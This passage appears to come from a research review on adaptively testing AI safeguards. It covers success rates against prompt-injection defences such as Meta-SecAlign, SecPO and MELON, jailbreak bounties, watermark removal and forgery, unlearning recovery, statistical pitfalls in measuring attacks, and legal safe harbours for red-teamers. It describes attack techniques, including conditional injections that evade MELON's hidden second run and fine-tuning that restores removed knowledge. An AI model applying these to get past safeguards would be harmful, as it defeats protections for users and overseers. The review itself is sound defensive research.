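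They also conclude that automated attacks are useful but not sufficient. Designers who train a defence against one automated attack until that attack fails would again be prepared only for an attack they already know.

The researchers think human attackers are still needed. They advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand and to make it easy for outsiders to try. They also say companies should tell human testers which defences are in place, which the researchers didn't do in their own competition.

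Their last lesson is that models make unreliable judges of success, which is why they checked all their attacks by hand.

One limit of the study is that its benchmarks differ. Making a model print a phrase is a different task from making an agent send an email, so StruQ's 100% doesn't mean that it is weaker than PIGuard.

Nasr and colleagues say they tested each defence in isolation, whereas companies usually combine several. But they also tested some pairs by running the other AgentDojo defences on the Meta-SecAlign model. The search attacker succeeded 82% of the time against Meta-SecAlign with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. A pair can be stronger than either defence alone, but none of these pairs came close to stopping the attacks. A real product might also limit queries, require a person's approval for risky actions or suspend suspicious accounts.

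The researchers assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how expensive it is to break. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could defeat it in a day. This is a reasonable standard for a claim of robustness, but a company may be satisfied with making attacks too expensive for most criminals. In practice, successful searches in the AgentDojo attacks usually took only a few dozen queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

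The finding that none of the twelve defences was robust doesn't extend to every published defence against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent plans all its actions before reading any untrusted text. Injected text can't add an action to a finished plan, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. They point out that such designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read a message before it knows what to do.

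### The designers' response

In a revised version of *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) accept the result, citing the study and writing that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". Their own gradient attack, on a set of simpler instructions, succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version and 98.1% of the time against the undefended model, so the training had some effect.

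Two of these designers then tried to build a stronger defence with Chawin Sitawarin, a co-author of the study by Nasr and colleagues who had run its search attacks. He had also helped to design StruQ, which that study broke. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign. It was trained on weak attacks, and its training objective tied the new model to the behaviour of an insecure one.

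Chen and colleagues tried to fix the training data by generating attacks during training. For each example, a program similar to the search attacker made 240 attempts against the current version of the model, and the model then trained on the best of them. This is adversarial training, the approach that had best protected image classifiers against attacks.

The problem with the objective needs a little arithmetic. Both defences train on pairs of answers to a text containing an injection. The good answer does what the user asked, and the bad one obeys the injection. Let R be the model's odds of giving the good answer over the bad one, divided by the same odds for a reference model. Leaving out a scaling constant, each pair influences training with a weight of

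1 / (1 + R).

Suppose the model currently gives the good and bad answers equal probability, so its odds are 1. For Meta-SecAlign, the reference is the undefended model reading the injected text. If that model gives the bad answer nine times the probability of the good one, its odds are 1/9, R is 9, and the weight is only 0.1. Training nearly stops, although the model still obeys the injection half the time. For SecPO, the reference is the undefended model reading the same text without the injection. If the good answer is then 90 times as probable as the bad one, R is 1/90 and the weight is about 0.99, so training continues to change the model strongly. The constant that Chen and colleagues used makes the difference between the two weights smaller but does not reverse it.

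Nasr and colleagues hadn't released their code, so Chen and colleagues rebuilt the search attack, and one of the original researchers confirmed that the copy was faithful. They ran it on the same 80 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The attack succeeded 81.3% of the time against the undefended model, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. The first two figures support the original finding that Meta-SecAlign gives almost no protection against this attack.

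The 8.8% is a large improvement, and both changes contributed. In another test on the same model, the search attack's success rate fell from 93.7% to 60.9% with stronger training attacks alone, and to 13.3% when the new objective was added. An attacker that used reinforcement learning, a type absent from SecPO's training, succeeded 1.8% of the time. The SecPO model completed about as many ordinary tasks as the undefended model.

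The result also qualifies the earlier conclusion by Nasr and colleagues that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only when it generates attacks against the model during training. The Qwen model was trained on a fixed collection of attacks that Chen and colleagues had generated against a smaller Llama model. A fixed collection can apparently work if its attacks are strong enough.

These results warrant caution because the designers ran the tests themselves and the training attacks came from the same broad family as the main test attack. The designers describe SecPO as working alone, but all their AgentDojo runs also used Prompt Sandwiching. The main tests exclude attackers who use the model's weights, even though the weights are public. Seven of the 80 attacks still succeeded, typically by presenting the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task.

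Chen and colleagues have released their version of the search attack. With cheaper models as the attacker, a full run on the 80 cases costs less than $200, so cost is no longer a good reason to skip an adaptive test.

### Other tests in 2026

Meta-SecAlign has become a common target, and attacks on it show how much the success rate depends on the attacker. *PISmith* (2026) introduces an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on only 100 examples. It worked on twelve benchmarks not used in its training.

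| Test | Model behind Meta-SecAlign | Attack | Attempts counted | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, *Meta-SecAlign* | Llama 70B | Fixed, AgentDojo | One fixed attack | 1.9% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Llama 70B | Search, AgentDojo | Up to 800 | 96% |
| *PISmith* | Llama 8B | Three search methods, 13 benchmarks | 1 | 11% to 21% |
| *PISmith* | Llama 8B | Reinforcement learning, 13 benchmarks | 1 | 87% |
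| *PISmith* | Llama 8B | Reinforcement learning, 13 benchmarks | 10 | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues, *SecPO* | Llama 8B | Search (TAP), one benchmark | Up to 800 | 84.6% |

TAP, the search method in the last row, is also one of the three that scored between 11% and 21% in the *PISmith* test. The benchmarks differ, but much of the gap probably arises because the *PISmith* test counted one attempt and the other counted up to 800. *PISmith* describes search attacks as far from threatening, but it bases this on the single-attempt figures, which don't measure the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

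*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the twelve defences on small open models. Adaptive attacks again succeeded more often than fixed ones, but less often than in the original tests. On a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the highest success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign had looked strong against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time. The rates may be lower than in the original tests because the attacker was weaker, or because small models are not capable enough to complete the attacker's task even when they attempt it.

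An output filter written in ordinary program code held in another test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to try to extract secrets that a model had been told to keep. The attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defensive set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The filter, which checked each answer before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

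This doesn't contradict the results for PromptGuard and the other learned filters, whose task is harder. A program can search an answer for a known secret, but the learned filters have to detect sentences that might mislead an agent, and there is no complete list of those to search for.

Meta, which makes PromptGuard, now advises developers to plan for injections that get through. In its Rule of Two, published three weeks after the study, Meta recommends that an agent do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrusted text, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate with the outside world. An agent that does all three should have a person supervising it or another reliable check. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and has access to private files could not send anything on its own.

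Willison considers this the best practical advice available and doubts that reliable defences will arrive soon. The rule limits the damage from an injection even when the injection goes undetected. It also prevents agents from doing much of what people want, such as answering their email unsupervised.

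## What a success rate measures

The top five teams in the NeurIPS contest removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images on average, according to Ding and colleagues. Full rewriting removed 87% of the text watermarks in the web-text tests by Li and colleagues, and the search attack by Nasr and colleagues beat Meta-SecAlign in 96% of cases. Anthropic's first bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a success rate of 0%. Each percentage is a share of something different, so these figures don't show that output filters are the strongest of these defences or that Meta-SecAlign is the weakest. Nasr and colleagues warn that even their figures for the twelve defences may not be comparable with each other.

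### What the tests count

| Test | Unit counted | Tries allowed | Quality condition | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS image contest | A marked image | Over 250 scored submissions per team | A separate score for damage to the images | The detector, then people for the final ranking |
| Li and colleagues, text watermarks | A text that the detector flagged before the attack | One final version of each text | None, or a grade of at least 3 out of 5 | The detector and a grading model |
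| Unlearning, WMDP questions | A multiple-choice question | One answer, once the attack is ready | None | An answer key |
| Unlearning, invented authors | A question combined with a type of prompt | Several revisions | At least a small part of the correct answer | A language model |
| Anthropic's first bounty | A whole set of ten questions | Many queries over two months | Half the detail of an unguarded model's answers | A language model with a rubric |
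| Anthropic's automated test | A prompt | One | A quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answers | A rubric |
| Nasr and colleagues, search attack | A user's task paired with an attacker's task | Up to 800 queries | None | An automatic check, confirmed by hand |

The choice of unit can greatly change a success rate. An attacker who gets answers to nine out of ten questions scores 90% if each question is scored separately, but 0% if success requires answers to all ten.

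The human competition run by Nasr and colleagues produced a similar contrast from a single set of data. Only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against Prompt Sandwiching on one version of GPT-5 Mini, but entrants eventually beat every challenge in the competition, a success rate of 100% per challenge. The entrants also had a harder task than the search attack, because they scored only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The search attack only had to make the agent complete the attacker's task.

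A success rate can also cover fewer cases than a reader would assume. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes a NeurIPS contest entry that removed the watermark from all 150 test images, with a quality loss of 0.130. The contest's formula turns this into a total of 0.130, better than the 0.157 that won the beige-box track, but the team finished fifth. The 150 images were probably the StegaStamp half of the track, while the ranking covered all 300.

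### Repeated attempts

If an attack has a chance p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same attack therefore scores 1% in a test that allows one try and 63% in a test that allows 100.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods gave one method many more tries than the other. The reported success rates were 89% and 31% on the same Llama 2 model. The method with the higher rate collected 392 answers to each question, eight from each of 49 model settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The other method collected only one answer. With 392 tries, an attack that has a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

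They then measured how often repetition alone would succeed, without any jailbreak. They asked an unmodified smaller Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful questions, 50 times each, at a setting that made its choice of words more random. For 83% of the questions, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. In an earlier comparison on the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other methods had scored below 60%. A new jailbreak method that gets many tries should at least beat simple repetition.

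The formula fails when the tries are not independent or their chances differ. Suppose half the questions have a 2% chance per try and the other half can never succeed. The average is still 1%, but 100 tries at each question will succeed on only about 43% of them. Sending the same text again to a model that always gives the same answer does not improve the chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

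### When the attacker can respond

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how an attacker's success rate grows when the attacker can react to the defender. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a language model does a job while an attacker controls part of what the model reads. In one, the model decides whether a conference should accept a weak paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. The attack succeeds if the model accepts the paper.

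Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Every pairing fought five battles in every scenario, for a total of 945. A battle ended at the first success or after 15 rounds. The attacker saw its earlier attempts, the defender's answers and feedback from the program that checked for success. The defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones, as if the attacker had opened a new chat.

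The table shows the share of battles that the attackers had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the battles ended after 15 rounds, a limit set only by the computing budget. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%, probably because they later revised the scoring.

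The table does not prove that the attackers learned anything, because each extra round also gives them another chance to succeed by luck. If every round had the first round's overall success rate, 3 in 945, the cumulative rate after 15 rounds would be 4.7%. The observed rate was 11.4%, but three successes are too few to estimate the first-round rate well.

A separate experiment on three of the scenarios gives better evidence on this question. Attackers with 15 tries won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the defender's answers, and none of 36 when they could see neither. The sample is small, and in two of the 13 wins the defender approved code that the attacker had apparently repaired. Even without those two wins, the difference is too large to put down to chance.

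The defender's memory also affects the result. In another experiment, attackers won 31 of 54 battles against defenders that started afresh each round and 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered the conversation. Testers should therefore report whether the defender could remember earlier attempts.

Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 winning sequences of attacks unchanged. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the same model and 12% on a different model. One success therefore doesn't mean that an attack is reliable, and testing a model with attacks collected against another can make it look safer than it is.

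The overall rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are too close to rank the two models, but their weaknesses differ. In larger tests with 60 battles per defender, attackers got Claude to reveal a previous user's password 30 times, GPT-5.4 six times and Gemini three times. In the conference scenario, they got Gemini to accept the paper 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Claude never. Adding more password scenarios to a benchmark would therefore make Claude look worse, while adding more fake reviews would do the same for Gemini.

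### What zero successes can show

When a test records no successes, statisticians often use the rule of three to estimate how high the true success rate could be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no successes in 300 random trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3/300, or 1%, because a higher true rate would produce 300 failures in a row less than 5% of the time.

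Success rates from small tests are much less certain. In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, each pairing had only five battles per scenario. Using a more exact method suited to small numbers, they calculate that no successes in five battles is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

The limit also applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same source as those in the test. In the experiment on learning, the attackers without access to earlier attempts won none of 36 battles, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 8% on their true success rate. The attackers with access won 36% of their battles against the same defenders in the same scenarios. The 8% limit may well be correct for the first group, but it does not apply to attackers who adapt.

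By the same reasoning, a bounty that nobody wins rules out little. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty found a universal jailbreak. If they were a random sample of some larger group of attackers, up to 3/183 of that group, or about 16 in every 1,000, might succeed with the same time and access. Using the number of queries instead of the number of participants would make this limit far too low, because one person's queries build on each other and are not independent trials.

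### Mistakes by the judge

Let p be the true success rate, s the share of true successes that the judge detects, and f the share of failures that the judge miscounts as successes. On average, the test will report

observed rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose an attack truly succeeds 2% of the time, and the judge detects 90% of successes but counts 5% of failures as successes. The observed rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. Almost three quarters of the recorded successes are mistakes. If the true rate were 50%, the observed rate with the same judge would be 47.5%. Judge error therefore matters most for strong defences, because there are more failures to miscount.

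Repeated tries make it more likely that a judge's mistake will be counted as a success. If the judge wrongly marks about 5% of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, a question that the model never answers harmfully still has a 99% chance of at least one false success in 100 tries.

Researchers who know s and f can correct the rate by calculating

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

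But they need to measure s and f for each system, because a judge may misread one model's answers more often than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if it detects 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe response typical of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

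Changing the definition of success can reverse a ranking of models. Jain and colleagues mostly checked particular fields in the defender's answer. When they searched the whole output for forbidden content instead, successes rose from 108 to 152. The success rate against Claude rose from 7.9% to 15.2% and the rate against GPT-5.4 from 9.5% to 10.8%, so Claude looked weaker than GPT-5.4 instead of stronger. Neither count is clearly right, since some of the extra cases only repeated text the attacker had supplied.

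An attacker who optimises for a score may also learn to fool the judge. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, the automated attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo the phrase but revealed little about the defence. The judge's error rate on ordinary answers would not predict this kind of mistake, so researchers need to check the successful attacks directly.

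Even when the judge scores the answers correctly, a success rate can mislead if some of the questions are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" questions and found that some were harmless, such as one asking how adult websites charge their subscribers. Of the ten questions about political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's rules. This category had the highest success rate on OpenAI's models, over 80%, in the study that introduced the set.

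### Success and usefulness together

An attack on a watermark is useful only if it removes the watermark and leaves usable content, and separate averages don't show how often it does both. If an attack removes the watermark from 70% of texts and leaves 50% of texts in good condition, the share with both properties could be anything from 20% to 50%. Li and colleagues avoid this by checking each text for both:

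joint rate = texts with the watermark removed and adequate quality / all attacked texts.

This total includes texts that the detector missed from the start, so a test should also report how often the detector worked before the attack.

The quality required of an attacked text can affect which attack succeeds more often. For SynthID on the Qwen model, targeted rewriting had a slightly higher success rate than full rewriting when Li and colleagues required a grade of 3, but a lower one (76% against 78%) when they required a 4. An attacked text may also get a low grade because the original was poor, so it helps to grade the originals too.

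The image contest averaged detection and quality separately over the whole set of images, then combined the two averages into one total. The total therefore can't show how many individual images were both unmarked and undamaged.

Measuring a filter takes two figures, the share of attacks it blocks and the share of harmless requests it blocks by mistake. Suppose one filter blocks 99% of attacks and 10% of harmless requests, and another blocks 95% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless requests. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, the first would wrongly block 100,000 of them and the second 1,000. The first would still score higher on a test that counts only attacks.

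A filter's attack success rate and false-alarm rate must come from the same version at the same threshold, because a provider can usually improve one by making the other worse. The result of Anthropic's first bounty, which tested a very strict prototype, can't be combined with the much lower false-alarm rates of later versions.

Allowing repeated attempts can make a defence look better than it is, as it can with an attack. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which teams built defences and had to keep the model helpful on harmless requests. One team's system passed 70.8% of the helpfulness tests on the first attempt and 89.6% when allowed up to three attempts, with a new question after each failure. The higher figure may overstate how helpful the system is in practice, because a user who gets a bad answer the first time may not ask again.

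### What a test should report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, compare only rates that measure the same thing, check that their questions are really harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. Together with the practices of the other studies, this suggests a minimum for any published success rate:

- the exact version and settings of the defence, and what the attacker knew and could see;
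- the unit counted, how the testers chose the cases, and the number of successes and cases behind each percentage;
- the number of tries, including practice, and whether the attacker and the defender could remember earlier ones;
- the criterion for success, including any quality condition, applied to each case;
- who or what judged the results, with error rates from a sample checked by hand;
- a range of uncertainty, especially when there were few cases or no successes;
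- the defence's false alarms or loss of usefulness, measured at the same settings;
- the number of crashed or missing runs and how the testers counted them.

Including battles in which the defender's software failed can noticeably change the success rate. In the competition run by Jain and colleagues, attackers won 23.2% of battles under the original scoring, but only 19.6% after the researchers excluded 838 battles with such failures.

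Testers should also keep a record of every attempt, because a published total is rarely enough to recalculate the rate under a different definition. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing data were not detailed enough. Jain and colleagues had saved every exchange, so they could apply a new scoring rule or a shorter limit on rounds without repeating any battles.

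## Attacks through an interface and attacks on a known algorithm

An attacker's knowledge of a defence is separate from their access to it. When a provider runs a system itself, outsiders can reach it only through an interface, such as a chat window or an API. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty, for example, knew the architecture of the filters but could only send messages and read the replies. Someone who downloads an unlearned model can inspect and change every weight, but may know nothing about the unlearning method.

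### What an interface withholds

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient in about the time it takes to run the model a few times. An attacker who only has an interface that returns a score must estimate the gradient, most simply by changing one input value at a time. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, so one such estimate takes about 150,000 queries. Better methods need fewer queries.

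Losing access to gradients matters less with text, where gradients are unreliable anyway. Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO, a prompting defence against jailbreaks, and succeeded 96% of the time with a gradient attack and 98% with a reinforcement-learning attack that doesn't use gradients. This is only one defence, and the reinforcement-learning attacker could still see the probability the model assigned to the harmful answer.

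Losing such scores is a bigger handicap. Suppose an attack requires ten correct choices between two options. If the system reports how many are correct, the attacker can change one choice at a time and finish within 11 queries. If it reports only whether all ten are correct, the attacker may need 1,024 queries. Real systems rarely give such a clear score, but a search still needs some sign of progress. Nasr and colleagues had a second model grade the visible output of the agents they attacked, which replaced part of the missing information.

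An interface can also hide which component refused. Researchers who test AI systems describe this problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). A filter may have caught the question, the model may have declined to answer, or the user interface may have cut the answer off. An attacker who can't tell these apart may spend days rewording a question that the input filter had already let through. An honest tester can also mistake a refusal by the model for a success of the filter. Anthropic separated the model's refusals from the filter's blocks by replaying bounty prompts against different combinations of safeguards, but an outsider could not have done so.

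Finally, the provider of a hosted system can change the model or limit or cut off queries at any time, whereas someone with a copy of the weights can attack the same model for years.

### How attackers make up for it

One substitute is to collect many outputs and estimate what the provider keeps secret. Watermark stealing works this way and needs little inside information. According to Shen and colleagues, it doesn't require the model's full vocabulary or its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, whereas another forgery method requires both.

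An attacker can also search using only the defence's verdict on each input. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) therefore describes probing attacks as a search for the smallest set of inputs that reveals how a classifier behaves.

Sometimes luck is enough. Milis and colleagues mention that an attacker can forge a watermark by generating texts until the detector flags one by mistake. If a detector wrongly flags one unmarked text in 1,000, and the attacker tries 1,000 independent rewordings of the same message, the chance of at least one false detection is

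1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This attack works against a detector that returns only yes or no. Limiting queries would stop most such attacks, but an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

The third substitute is to practise on another model and hope that the attack transfers. *Security Matters* reports that an altered input that fools one classifier often fools another, even if the two learned from different data or use entirely different algorithms. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) describes such attacks on remotely hosted systems and argues that protecting these systems depends on blocking transfer.

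Attacks seem to transfer best when the practice model shares the defence's design. The winners of the NeurIPS contest trained on a public StegaStamp encoder, and their attack also worked on the organisers' modified version. Łucki and colleagues designed altered questions with one RMU model, and those questions helped them attack a larger one. By contrast, when Jain and colleagues took successful attacks on agents and repeated the attacks unchanged, 67% of trials succeeded on the same model but only 12% on a different one.

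Even a 12% success rate could be enough for an attacker who prepares several attacks. If each of 20 attacks had an independent 12% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%. The true figure is probably lower because attacks that fail on a model tend to fail for the same reason. Still, the provider sees only the final attempts, not the practice, so its monitoring has much less activity to analyse.

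### MELON with and without knowledge of the design

The tests of MELON, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, show how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker whose access stays the same. MELON does a hidden second run of the agent, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary, and compares the tool calls from the two runs. The defence relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run.

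The search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about MELON. By chance, it found texts that triggered the harmful call only in the run with the user's real request. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker the MELON paper and full knowledge of the implementation. The attacker quickly found a conditional strategy, in which the injected text has different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

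The same search succeeded every time against the undefended model, so MELON stopped 24% of attacks (about 19 of 80) while its design was secret and 5% (about 4 of 80) once the attacker knew it. Most of its protection therefore came from secrecy. The informed attacker needed a median of 13 queries per success, compared with 14 when there was no defence.

These figures support both sides of the argument over secrecy. Hiding the design had a measurable effect, but an attacker who knew nothing about it still won three quarters of the time. The comparison covers one model, and Nasr and colleagues warn that results vary widely between runs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

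The human competition gives some further support for the value of secrecy. Entrants didn't know whether they faced a defence, and the share of successful submissions was lower on five of the six models with MELON, but higher on five of the six with PromptGuard.

### Results by level of access

The table gives the main results for each defence. A dash means that none of these tests produced a comparable figure at that level of access, and "n/a" means that the level doesn't apply. The percentages measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row, and even then only with care.

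| Defence and attack | No-box | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS image watermarks, removal | – | – | 95.7% (method unknown), 96.3% (method named) | – |
| SynthID for images, removal by UnMarker | About 79% | – | – | – |
| Gumbel-max text watermark, removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | Close to white-box | 99.9% |
| Gumbel-max text watermark, forgery by editing 10% of words | 0.2% | 0.3% | Close to white-box | 56.3% |
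| Green-list text watermark, forgery by De-Mark | n/a | 82% to 96% | 98% to 100% | – |
| SynthID-Text, removal by full rewriting | 93% | – | – | – |
| Split-key text watermark, forgery by editing 20% of words | – | – | – | 18.8%, or 44.7% if the attacker expects the tampering test |
| Claude's text watermark | – | – | – | – |
| RMU and NPO unlearning, recovery of biology knowledge | n/a | Little from RMU with simple prompts | – | Full, after training on 1,000 examples |
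| Anthropic's filters, universal jailbreaks | n/a | None in the first bounty, one in the demo, four in a later bounty | – | – |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and Meta-SecAlign | n/a | 95% to 99% | – | 47% for Meta-SecAlign, on simpler tasks |
| SecPO | n/a | 8.8% | – | – |
| MELON | n/a | 76% (design unknown), 95% (design known) | – | – |
| RPO | n/a | – | 98% | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel | n/a | – | Every case | – |
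| Four filters against prompt injection | n/a | – | 71% to 94% | – |

The table lists the NeurIPS results under grey-box access because the leaderboard gave entrants a score for the whole set of images. For De-Mark, the columns refer to access to the model, since the attacker never saw the detector. For the split-key watermark, the attacker saw all of the public detector's token scores but nothing from the private detector.

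Very few defences have been tested at more than one level of access, and those tests often differ in other ways too. The two De-Mark figures come from different research teams. The 47% for Meta-SecAlign comes from its designers' gradient attack on easier instructions, so it doesn't show that having the weights makes an attacker weaker. Only Milis and colleagues varied the access systematically while keeping the watermark and the questions the same.

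The white-box cell for Anthropic's filters is empty because outsiders can't get the weights, so nobody outside the company can say how much of their strength the filters would keep if the weights leaked.

### Where access matters most

Removing a text watermark takes little access because almost any thorough rewording destroys the pattern. A forger has to create the right pattern, which is hard without seeing the token scores, so providers most need to keep those scores private. A forger can still learn the pattern from the model's outputs, though a longer window makes that harder.

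For unlearning, whether the developer releases the weights matters more than what it hides about the method. Simple prompts recovered little of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove, but a short fine-tuning run recovered nearly all of it. After release, the developer can't take the weights back or see who is retraining them.

Defences against prompt injection lie between these cases. The search attack on Meta-SecAlign needed neither weights nor scores from inside the model, so hiding them would not have prevented it. But the attacker saw how the agent responded to each attempt. Someone who plants an instruction in a stranger's email usually sees nothing unless the attack works, and would probably have to practise on a similar agent first.

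### Rate limits, logs, bans and updates

A provider that runs its own system can respond during an attack by limiting queries, logging suspicious requests, closing accounts or changing the defence.

Rate limits work best against attacks that need a lot of data. DITTO, one of the forgery attacks, used 10,000 outputs. At a limit of 100 queries a day, one account would take 100 days to collect that many, though 100 accounts could do it in a day. The same limit would hardly affect the informed attack on MELON, which usually needed about a dozen queries.

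Logs help a provider link those accounts, notice repeated near-misses and retrain its filters on attacks that got through. Account bans then make each new attempt more expensive. Updates can disable an attack that took weeks to develop, especially if the provider doesn't announce them and the attacker can't tell what has changed.

All of this also makes honest testing harder. A researcher looking for a jailbreak sends much the same messages as a criminal, so an automatic system may ban both. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research by March 2024, Midjourney most often. Reid Southen, an artist investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works, told VentureBeat that the company had banned him three times, at a cost of nearly $300. In VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal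 safe harbor*, he says the first ban came within eight hours of his starting to investigate and post results. Companies also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account.

A criminal may accept such losses as part of the work, but a researcher can lose access needed for other projects. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers wait to see what happens to others before they start. Some study milder problems or share findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did this research, so it leaves out anyone the risk deterred completely.

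Silent updates also make conflicting results hard to interpret. Suppose one team reports that an attack works 20% of the time, and a second team finds a month later that it never works. The first result may have been wrong, or the provider may have fixed the flaw in between. Without a record of versions, nobody outside the company can tell which. Longpre and colleagues therefore list continued access to an unchanging model among the things researchers need. Anthropic's public demo provided this for only a week.

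A provider could keep a frozen copy for approved testers and go on updating the public service. This would cost money, and a frozen copy with known flaws would need protection.

### Terms of service and the law

Company rules can forbid the testing. Longpre and colleagues found that the 2024 terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar attempts to get past safeguards. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of a researcher who wants to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess a national security threat, which the companies' policies didn't allow.

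Several companies promised not to pursue security researchers, but the promises mostly covered work on traditional problems such as break-ins to user accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their promises offer little reassurance to someone about to publish an embarrassing result.

In the United States, two laws add to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop a company from suing. The policy also covers research into security flaws, and it's unclear whether being able to persuade a chatbot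 to produce harmful text counts as a security flaw.

Researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study harmful, biased or infringing output from generative AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. According to the decision (Federal Register, 2024), the research is important, but an exemption would not help because the researchers' difficulties come from the companies' control of their platforms and not from section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency, had supported an exemption. It thought the law didn't apply to most of the research but might apply to certain prompts, and it believed academics who said the law discouraged them.

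The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* views the refusal positively because the Office's reasoning implies that common testing techniques don't violate section 1201. That would remove one legal threat, but a company could still close the researcher's account, which is the more likely reprisal.

### Safe harbours for researchers

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. It would also waive any terms that forbid the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, let them appeal, and restore any access it removed by mistake.

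In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, protect private data and report flaws promptly. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for their use of the system, or an independent body could review suspensions afterwards. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to US policymakers that June in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

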